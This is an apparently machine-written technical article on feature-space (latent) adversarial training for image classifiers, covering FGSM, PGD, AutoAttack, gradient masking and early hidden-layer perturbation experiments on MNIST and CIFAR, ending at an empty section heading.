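# Feature-space adversarial training in vision and classical deep learning

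## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and adversarial training

Feature-space adversarial training is a family of methods for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for the small change that most damages the network's prediction, and the network learns to predict correctly despite it. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, while the feature-space version changes the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers have tested these methods since 2013, mostly on image classifiers, hoping to improve accuracy on ordinary images as well as protect against tampering with the pixels. Whether protection against changes inside the network also protects against changes to the pixels is partly a mathematical question.

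An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A deep network computes f in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An experimenter can split the network at any layer and write f = g∘h, meaning f(x) = g(h(x)). The first part, h, turns the image into hidden activations, also called features or latents, and the second part, g, turns those activations into class scores.

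### Small changes that fool a classifier

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an image x that f classifies correctly as another valid image within distance ε of x that f puts in a different class. ε is the perturbation budget. Distance is usually either the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or its ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which means each pixel value can move by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255.

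*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a dot product to explain why such small input changes can fool a network. Suppose a unit computes w·x, with n weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a shift of 0.01 in each can change the sum by about 31 times the average weight magnitude.

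The same reasoning gives the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and y the correct label. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and takes one full-size step along its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

For logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function, this is exactly the most damaging change the ℓ∞ budget allows. For a deep network it is an approximation, though often good enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, though people can still read them.

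Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and, after each one, projects the result back into the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)))

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The loss is a complicated function of the image, so PGD isn't guaranteed to find its maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD doesn't find.

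### Training against the attack

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network on them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, and the error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and framed the procedure as two nested optimizations. The inner one changes the image within the budget to raise the loss, and the outer one changes the weights to lower that raised loss. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change fools the network on it. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a small loss on PGD examples does not guarantee that the trained network resists every permitted change.

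Papers on the subject report two numbers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images. Robust accuracy, a term that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues, originally meant accuracy on the test set under PGD with a fixed step size. People now use the term for other attacks too, so the figure means little unless the paper also states the attack and the budget.

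Clean and robust accuracy trade off against each other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones, all at the 8/255 budget. The most robust model had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on clean images. Much of that gap could come from better architectures, so Bunzel also matched models to ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The average loss of clean accuracy was still 7.59 percentage points. Perturbing hidden layers is appealing largely because it might reduce this loss.

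### When attacks fail for the wrong reason

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack proves very little because the search may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound is loose when the attack is weak.

Gradient masking, a classic failure, makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an easy way around defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it, and feeds them to the defended model. Up to 71.25% of these examples fooled a model trained on perturbations of size 0.15, but the attack no longer worked on a model trained on perturbations of size 0.3.

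Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained on single-step attacks can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved near each training image that a single gradient step fails to find a damaging perturbation. The paper compared the loss reached by a single-step attack with the loss reached by an iterative one. The single-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss on an ordinary ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection) and 7% on one trained against single-step attacks. Training had made the single-step attack less effective, so the apparent robustness was partly an artifact.

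A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven relied on designs that obstruct gradients, for example through non-differentiable operations, randomness at test time or very long chains of computation. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was among the two that did not depend on masking. Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that a reader can look for in a results table:

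- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's weights beats one with access.
- An unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A bigger budget brings no more successes.

The usual PGD test overstated robustness even when defenses did not deliberately obstruct it. Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. PGD's progress depends heavily on the chosen step size, and the loss tends to plateau after a few iterations, so a large iteration count is not evidence of a strong attack. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks toward zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all class scores by a large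 constant is enough to cause this without changing any prediction.

Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody adjusts for the defense at hand:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides one gap between class scores by another, so that rescaling the scores cancels out. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
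- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into a chosen wrong class, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget.
- Square Attack is a random search. It sees only the scores and needs no gradient at all.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD-CE alone left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Much of the early work on hidden-layer training predates AutoAttack, so its reported robust accuracies are probably too high.

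Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it misses some weaknesses. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses defenses that add dummy classes to the output. An attack can meet its objective by pushing the image into a dummy class without defeating the defense, so the measured robustness is again too high. A new defense still needs to be tested with attacks designed specifically against it.

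### Moving the perturbation inside

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes one thing in the min-max problem. With θ for all the weights in g and h, E for the average over training data, and r for the budget in the hidden layer, the two objectives are:

**Perturbing the input:** min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x + δ)), y) ]

**Perturbing the hidden layer:** min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

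Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) set out the same pair of objectives in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. FGSM and PGD work for both, since they only need a gradient with respect to whatever they perturb. In the second objective, that gradient only has to pass through g, so finding the perturbation takes less compute when the network is split at a late layer. The outer minimization can still update both h and g.

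The budgets ε and r are in different units, and the relation between the objectives depends on this. A permitted pixel change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, displaces the hidden state by h(x + δ) − h(x). If every such displacement fits inside the hidden budget r, and g gives the correct label everywhere in that budget around h(x), then no permitted pixel change can fool the classifier. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) applies this argument to the activations of the last layer to build a certification method. The method draws an outer boundary around all the activations that permitted pixel changes can produce, and checks that no point inside it changes the class.

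Both assumptions can fail. If r is too small, some pixel changes move the activations outside the region where g is safe. Making r large enough to prevent this usually expands the region to include hidden states that no permitted image change can produce, and perhaps that no image can produce.

A two-pixel example shows both failures. Let h(x) = ReLU(2x₁, 0.5x₂) and let the score be h₁ − 3h₂, where a positive score means the input is classified correctly. At x = (1, 1), the activations are (2, 0.5) and the score is 0.5. Both budgets use the ℓ∞ norm, and pixels may exceed 1 for simplicity.

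| Pixel budget ε | Worst score under pixel attack | Hidden budget r | Worst score under hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 (safe) | 0.2 | −0.3 (fooled) |
| 0.15 | −0.025 (fooled) | 0.1 | 0.1 (safe) |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker's worst input is x = (0.9, 1.1). It gives activations of (1.8, 0.55) and a score of 1.8 − 1.65 = 0.15, which is still correct. The first activation moved by 0.2, so r must be at least 0.2 to cover every change in activations that a permitted pixel change can cause. But a hidden budget of 0.2 also lets the second activation move by 0.2, giving (1.8, 0.7) and a score of −0.3. This error is a false alarm, because x₂ would have to rise by 0.4 to produce those activations, four times the permitted change.

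At ε = 0.15, the attacker can choose x = (0.85, 1.15). This gives activations of (1.7, 0.575) and a score of −0.025, so the classifier is wrong. A hidden-layer attack with r = 0.1 can only reach activations of (1.9, 0.6), where the score is still positive at 0.1, so someone who tested only the hidden layer would conclude that the classifier is robust.

The guarantee understates the classifier's robustness here. A hidden-layer attack lowers the score by 4r, so g is safe for r below 0.125. Containment requires r = 2ε, so the guarantee covers pixel budgets below 0.0625. A pixel attack lowers the score by only 3.5ε, so the classifier holds up to about 0.143, more than twice the guaranteed budget.

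The table's top row also matters for interpreting experiments. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that classifiers trained against pixel attacks remain highly vulnerable to small hidden-layer perturbations. This may be a real weakness, but a classifier can show the same vulnerability even if it is fully robust to attacks within its pixel budget.

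### Choosing the hidden budget

If h never stretches distances by more than a factor K, then choosing r = Kε is enough. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) applies this in reverse, converting a certified ball around the features into a scaled ball around the input. For ordinary deep networks, however, K can be very large when it is estimated by multiplying the worst-case stretch of each layer. Wong and Kolter found such layerwise bounds looser than their own by many orders of magnitude.

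A finer method gives each neuron its own range. In the two-pixel example, allowing h₁ to move by 2ε and h₂ by 0.5ε fits the reachable states exactly. Interval bound propagation computes such ranges one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used it to train networks with provable robustness in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The ranges don't capture how neurons move together, so the resulting box has corners that no image reaches. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be quite weak for networks in general, though training can adapt a network until the bound is tight.

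Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, come closest to joining the two traditions. They compute a box containing the possible activations partway through the network, then run PGD inside it to find what they call latent adversarial examples. The box is too big and PGD falls short of the true maximum, so the two errors partly cancel. This improved on earlier certified methods, but on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they could prove only 22% of test images safe at a budget of 1/255. Certified accuracies remain far below the robust accuracies measured with attacks.

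Latent adversarial training, as the second objective defines it, does not include this calculation. The experimenter picks r, often by trying several values. Casper and colleagues see an advantage in the states that real inputs cannot produce, because they want to protect against failures that developers have not foreseen, and an adversary confined to known kinds of input change would never trigger those. For someone who wants pixel robustness at a stated ε, the same states are mostly a drawback, since part of the training goes toward situations that cannot arise.

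A fixed r also lets training reduce the hidden-layer loss by inflating activations, with no gain against pixel attacks. If we multiply every activation in the example by 10 and divide the weights of g by 10, the classifier computes the same function, and the pixel attack at ε = 0.15 still fools it. But the hidden attack with r = 0.2 now lowers the score only to 0.42, instead of −0.3. Measuring the budget relative to each neuron's usual range would prevent this, although Casper and colleagues tried a normalized distance and found no clear difference in their results. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that networks with unbounded activations responded to hidden-layer perturbations by making those activations very large.

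## The first hidden-layer experiments, 2013–2014

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to train a network on adversarially perturbed hidden activations. Most of their paper is about how easily tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. The training experiment, which takes up a single paragraph, tested whether adversarial examples could improve accuracy on ordinary images.

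### A pool of adversarial examples for each layer

FGSM did not exist yet, and the attack in this experiment had no fixed budget. Given an image x and a wrong class l, it searches for the smallest change r that makes the network output l. Szegedy and colleagues approximated this by minimizing

c‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), l)

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm, and searching for a value of c at which the changed image landed in class l. The attack is slow because every example needs its own optimization.

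The network was a small MNIST digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. Its hidden units were sigmoids, which map any number into the range from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples separately for each layer's output and kept a pool for each layer. They mixed the pools into the ordinary training data, continually replaced a random part of each pool with new examples, and alternated between layers during training. An adversarial example for a hidden layer is a list of activations, and they used it to train only the layers above.

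The resulting network misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. It used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not dropout, which switches off random units during training. A network of this size gets about 1.6% wrong with weight decay alone, and carefully applied dropout brings that down to about 1.3%. Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they generated adversarial examples for every layer's output. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the pixels or the lower layers.

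This is thin evidence. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so the three error rates correspond to about 160 mistakes with weight decay, 130 with dropout and just under 120 with adversarial training. Counts of that size typically vary by about 11 in either direction by chance. The gain over weight decay is probably real, but the gain over dropout could easily be luck. Szegedy and colleagues did not report how much the results varied between training runs or how much each layer contributed, and left a systematic comparison of layers to future work.

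Perturbing the input alone can be enough, contrary to the claim that every layer needs perturbing. In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) trained sigmoid networks on FGSM-perturbed digits, with a pixel budget of 0.08 and no hidden-layer perturbation. The error rate was 1.15% with 400 units per layer and 0.95% with 1,200, against a published 1.60% for an ordinary sigmoid network with 800. Nøkland used the test set in early experiments, which may have lowered these error rates slightly, but the gain is large. These networks were at least four times as wide as the 2013 network, and the attack was different. Either difference could explain why pixel perturbations were not enough for Szegedy and colleagues.

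### The scaling escape

A year after the first experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, tried hidden-layer perturbations with FGSM and came to prefer perturbing the pixels. Their main networks used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums of their inputs. As with ReLUs, their output has no upper limit, and adding fixed-size perturbations to these layers led to the inflated activations described earlier.

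A ReLU network can multiply its hidden activations by 10 without changing its output, because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z) and the next layer's weights can be divided by 10 to compensate. A fixed perturbation added between the two layers then has a tenth of its former effect.

The training loss rewards this. Suppose two ReLU units output (0.6, 0.2) for some image, the next layer computes the score 2h₁ − 3h₂, and a positive score is correct. The clean score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. An ℓ∞ perturbation with r = 0.3 lowers the score by 0.3 × (2 + 3) = 1.5. If training inflates the activations by a factor k and shrinks the next weights to match, the attacked score becomes 0.6 − 1.5/k. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the figures are:

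| k | Activations | Next weights | Clean score | Attacked score | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | (2, −3) | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.241 |
| 10 | (6, 2) | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.493 |
| 100 | (60, 20) | (0.02, −0.03) | 0.6 | 0.585 | 0.443 |

The loss without an attack is 0.437, so at k = 100 the adversary has almost no effect on the training objective, even though the classifier's output for every image is the same as at k = 1. Training can't weaken pixel perturbations this way because it can't rescale the pixel values, which come from the data.

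Training does not always inflate activations enough to ruin the method. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, added Gaussian noise of fixed size to the pixels and hidden units of a ReLU network. Their best network made 85 errors on the MNIST test set, compared with 154 for a network without noise and 110 for one with dropout. They also tried noise whose variance grew with a unit's average activation, which makes inflation less useful, and it did slightly worse, with 92 errors. However, random noise is much weaker than a worst-case perturbation, which pushes every unit in the harmful direction, because the effects of random noise on different units partly cancel. Training therefore gains less from inflating activations to drown out random noise.

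### Ways to close the escape

One remedy is to set the budget relative to the activations' usual size. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) had the same scaling problem in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, where they measured how far hidden activations lie from the decision boundary. Rescaling two adjacent layers could make those distances arbitrarily large. They computed the variance of each unit's activation across the training data, added these variances up, and divided every distance by the square root of the total. Multiplying the activations by 10 multiplies both the distance and the square root by 10, so the ratio does not change. A hidden budget set as a fixed fraction of that square root would likewise grow with the activations.

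Normalizing the activations before perturbing them has a similar effect. Batch normalization does this for hidden units, and later work on text did it for word embeddings. Multiplicative perturbations also work. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* of their 2016 textbook, count this among the strengths of dropout, which multiplies activations by zero or one. The larger a unit's activation, the larger the perturbation when dropout removes it. Weight decay also offers some protection, since multiplying a layer's incoming weights by 10 multiplies their squared penalty by 100.

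Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the hidden activations. A rotation of 0.1 radians moves a vector of length 1 by about 0.1 and a vector of length 10 by about 1, so a network gains no advantage from larger activations. They successfully trained maxout networks this way, but the improvement was much smaller than from perturbing the pixels. The network's ability to scale up its activations therefore can't be the only reason that pixel perturbations did better, unless rotations are too easy to resist. They may be, since small rotations of the input also gave weaker results than FGSM, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that such examples were less difficult for the network.

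Activations can't grow indefinitely in networks whose units saturate, meaning that their outputs level off at a maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested such networks, including the Rust model, which comes from research on the visual cortex of macaques. In these networks, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the pixels.

### The last hidden layer

Goodfellow and colleagues had a separate objection to perturbing the last hidden layer. They argued that adversarial training is clearly useful only if the part of the network above the perturbation has the capacity to resist it. A network with at least one sufficiently large hidden layer has that capacity because it can approximate any function, including one that stays flat around each training example. The last hidden layer is followed only by a linear layer and a sigmoid or softmax that turns class scores into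 probabilities. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so it can't be flat near the training examples and steep between them.

In the example above, the perturbation with r = 0.3 lowers the score by 1.5 points at (0.6, 0.2), and it would do the same at any other activations. Halving the weights reduces the drop to 0.75, but it also reduces the clean score to 0.3, so the attacked prediction is still wrong. Dropping h₂ and using 2h₁ alone would give a clean score of 1.2 and an attacked score of 0.6, so the prediction would be correct even under attack. But the classifier could then no longer separate images that differ only in h₂. The likely result is underfitting, where the network fails to fit even its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this, and their best results with hidden-layer perturbations never involved the last hidden layer.

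The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the activations being fixed. If training also updates the layers below, they can move the classes apart until a linear boundary has a large enough margin on both sides. This is easy with unbounded units, though some of the added margin may come only from rescaling.

It also fits poorly with the 2013 result. That network had only two hidden layers, so the higher layers that Szegedy and colleagues found most useful presumably included the last one. Adversarial examples for that layer's output could train only the linear-softmax layer. Perhaps this did little harm because the attack looked for the smallest change that altered the prediction. A linear layer can often correct such an example by shifting its boundary slightly, while correcting examples made with a large fixed budget may require a wider margin than the activations allow.

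Later studies disagree about which layer to perturb, partly because researchers had different goals. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, sought the lowest clean error on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. In a 110-layer network, perturbing a fairly deep layer gave lower error than perturbing either an early layer or the class scores. Li's method is only partly adversarial, since it raises the loss for classes with below-average accuracy and lowers it for the rest. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) reports that, for robustness, shallow layers matter more than deep ones and perturbing only the shallow ones is enough.

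### How far the two papers conflict

Goodfellow and colleagues called the evidence on where to perturb "inconsistent" and noted that the 2013 result came from a sigmoid network. This explains much of the difference in results, because a sigmoid's output can't exceed 1, so training can't make it ten times larger and shrink the next layer's weights to match.

The 2013 procedure would have discouraged inflated activations even with ReLUs. Its hidden-layer examples trained only the layers above the perturbation, so they did not push the layers below to produce larger activations. The attack also adapted to the scale of the activations. In the ReLU example, the Euclidean distance from the activations to the decision boundary is about 0.17 at k = 1 and 1.7 at k = 10. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change would take a step ten times as long at k = 10, while FGSM with a fixed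 budget would fall short of the boundary.

Some disagreement remains over saturating networks, where Szegedy and colleagues found perturbing higher layers more useful than perturbing the pixels and Goodfellow and colleagues found little difference. The published numbers can't settle this because Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rates for their hidden-layer runs. With pixel perturbations, the error of a large maxout network fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs. This is well below the 1.2% reported in 2013, but the network had 1,600 units per layer instead of 100 and used dropout, so the comparison is weak evidence about which layer to perturb.

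Both papers evaluated hidden-layer training by accuracy on clean images. Neither reported whether training on perturbed activations made a network any harder to fool by changing the input pixels.

Huang, Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015). They trained networks with two hidden layers and attacked them with pixel changes of Euclidean length 1.5. The last column gives accuracy under their most damaging attack.

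| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7% | 7.4% |
| Dropout | 98.2% | 19.3% |
| Hidden-layer perturbation | 98.6% | 64.6% |
| Pixel perturbation | 99.0% | 86.2% |

Training on perturbed activations also improved robustness to pixel perturbations, but training on perturbed pixels was better on both measures. The networks differed somewhat in size. The attacks used a single linear approximation of the network, so the robust accuracies are probably too high.

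On CIFAR-10, hidden-layer adversarial training hurt both clean accuracy and robustness. Huang and colleagues perturbed the activations entering the last two layers of a convolutional network and used batch normalization to keep training stable. Clean accuracy was 83.2%, and accuracy under pixel changes of length 0.5 was 57.4%, compared with 89.5% and 68.7% with dropout and batch normalization but no adversarial training. Huang and colleagues noticed that a small change to the pixels grew into a much larger change at the hidden layer, which made it hard to get both accuracy and robustness from hidden-layer training. They left how to prevent this growth as an open problem.

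## Regularizing every layer with the previous batch's gradients

Huang and colleagues lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they perturbed the upper layers of a convolutional network. Two years later, in *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training*, Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017) reported higher accuracy on the same data when they perturbed layers throughout much deeper networks. Their main aim was regularization, discouraging a network from fitting quirks of its training set so that it does better on new images. They also tested whether the method protected against pixel attacks.

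### The cached-gradient algorithm

A network trains on small batches of images. For each batch, a forward pass computes the activations and the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every layer's activations, because the weight updates depend on it. Ordinary training then throws these gradients away. The cached-gradient method keeps their signs and uses them to perturb the next batch:

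1. Run the first batch normally. At each convolutional block c, store the signs of the gradient from the backward pass, r_c = sign(∇_c L).
2. Run the next batch forward, replacing the activations a_c at each block with a_c + ε_c · r_c.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed activations, update the weights, and overwrite each r_c with the signs from this new backward pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends, then remove the perturbations. The finished network has the same architecture and speed as an ordinary one.

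Each image therefore receives the gradient of a different image, the one in the same position in the previous batch.

This adds little training time because the gradients already exist. FGSM training needs an additional forward and backward pass to find each perturbation, which roughly doubles the training time, and the layer-by-layer pools of Szegedy and colleagues needed a separate optimization for every example. *Adversarial Noise Layer* (You, Ye and colleagues, 2018) reports timings for a close variant of the cached-gradient method on VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers. A pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 15.83 seconds with cached gradients, 11% longer than the 14.26 seconds without them. Computing fresh gradients for every batch took 27.57 seconds.

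Sankaranarayanan and colleagues put the perturbation after batch normalization and before the ReLU. They set its size separately for each layer, as ε_c = ε · (M − m), where M and m are the largest and smallest gradient values at that layer. They chose ε from 10, 20 and 30 using held-out data for VGG on CIFAR-10, then reused that value for the other CIFAR networks.

This scaling rule makes inflated activations, the problem that troubled Goodfellow and colleagues, even more effective at weakening the perturbation. If a layer's activations grow tenfold, the gradient shrinks to a tenth, and so does the perturbation. Relative to the activations, the perturbation becomes 100 times smaller, compared with 10 times smaller if its size were fixed. Batch normalization only partly prevents this, since it normally ends by multiplying each channel by a learned factor that training can increase. The accuracy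 gains suggest that activations did not grow enough during training to ruin the method.

### Why another image's gradient might do harm

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wanted perturbations that move an image's activations toward a wrong class. Finding the most confusing class for every image would take too long, so they used gradients from images of other classes and argued that these point toward an "adversarial class". A random shuffle is enough because, with ten equally common classes, about nine images in ten get a gradient from a different class.

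The argument has a gap, which is easiest to see at the class scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. Suppose the previous image was a dog, and the network gave it probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for cat. The gradient is −0.4 for dog, +0.3 for horse and +0.1 for cat. Adding it to the scores of a cat image that the network nearly mistakes for a horse makes a mistake more likely. But if the network had mostly confused the dog with a cat, adding the gradient would have raised the cat score most and made a mistake less likely. With only two classes, adding a gradient from an image of the other class always makes a mistake less likely.

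You et al. measured how similar gradients from different images are, using a small network after three rounds of training on MNIST. Gradients from two images of the digit 0 had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The averages for a 0 paired with each of the other nine digits ranged from −0.13 to 0.09. They concluded that using the previous batch's gradients is not guaranteed to raise the loss.

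Yet gradients from a previous input can be very damaging. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed every layer of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at test time, using gradients from the previous image. For comparison, they attacked the pixels with FGSM, using each image's own gradient.

| ε | FGSM on the pixels | Previous image's gradients, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.05 | 53.3% | 48.6% |
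| 0.1 | 41.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.2 | 33.9% | 14.2% |

Random perturbations of the same intensity had far less effect. In a plot of the last layer's features for two classes, the classes stayed clearly separate under random noise but became mixed up under perturbations from the previous batch's gradients.

These findings can be reconciled if a gradient, even one from the wrong image, lies along directions to which the network is unusually sensitive and which a random direction mostly misses. The previous image's gradient would then change the class scores substantially. The change may be helpful for some images, but large erratic shifts at every layer would still disrupt the predictions. On this account, the method works by adding noise along sensitive directions, and the class of the previous image matters little.

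Sankaranarayanan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the table, that perturbing hidden layers has a much more adversarial effect than perturbing the input. The comparison can't support this, because it compares perturbing every layer with perturbing only the input, using the same ε throughout. The first convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16 outputs 65,536 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, 21 times as many as the image contains, and a dozen more layers follow. Small changes to that many numbers add up, as the dot-product argument of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts. An ε of 0.1 for pixels also isn't comparable to an ε of 0.1 for normalized activations. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied the previous batch's gradients to the pixels alone, accuracy hardly changed.

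### Accuracy on clean images

The method improved clean accuracy on every network in the main comparison. ResNets are deep networks with shortcut connections that skip layers, and the number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. AlexNet is an older, shallower design.

| Network | Data | Ordinary training | Cached gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.65% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 91.1% |
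| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| VGG | CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.1% | 59.2% |

The CIFAR figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less, so most of the gains are much larger than the variation between runs, though the gain for VGG on CIFAR-10 is doubtful. The ordinary ResNets began to overfit in long training runs, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues stopped them early and reported their best results, which if anything favors the baseline. The perturbed networks kept improving and needed no early stopping.

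These networks were trained with random horizontal flips but without random crops, a common way to vary the training images, so they had more overfitting to reduce than a well-tuned network would. WideResNets, which are ResNets with many more channels per layer, are a harder test because they were trained with both. The error of WRN-28-10 fell from 4.00% to 3.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.25% to 17.1% on CIFAR-100. A deeper WideResNet with dropout and 40% more parameters had a higher CIFAR-100 error of 18.3%.

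However, the WideResNet results came from a variant of the method that weights the losses on clean and perturbed activations equally and takes twice as long to train. The comparison also used previously published baseline errors instead of rerunning the baselines.

Dropout is the obvious rival, since it too disturbs hidden activations during training at little cost. The comparison used VGG:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
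|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| Dropout | 91.5% | 70.5% |
| Cached gradients | 91.3% | 72.3% |
| Both | 92.1% | 73.1% |

Later descriptions of this result conflict. The abstract of the 2018 conference version, *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, calls the method a stronger regularizer than dropout. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) says it generalizes worse than dropout. Dropout was ahead by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and behind by 1.8 on CIFAR-100, so neither description is right for both datasets. Combining the two methods gave the best result on both, which suggests that they partly do different things.

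The CIFAR-100 column may be unreliable. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say this experiment used no data augmentation, but the CIFAR-100 figures without dropout are identical to those in their main results, which used random flips. Removing the flips lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 89.4%, so the match on CIFAR-100 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

They also varied how many layers of VGG to perturb. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.4% with no perturbation and 89.5% when they perturbed only the first group of layers. It rose to 89.6%, 90.2%, 91.1% and 91.3% as they added each deeper group in turn. They read this as agreeing with Szegedy and colleagues, who had found higher layers more useful. The third and fourth groups brought most of the gain, but each step also increased the number of perturbed layers, and no run perturbed the deep layers alone. The deep layers might therefore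 help only in combination with the earlier ones.

### Robustness to single-step attacks

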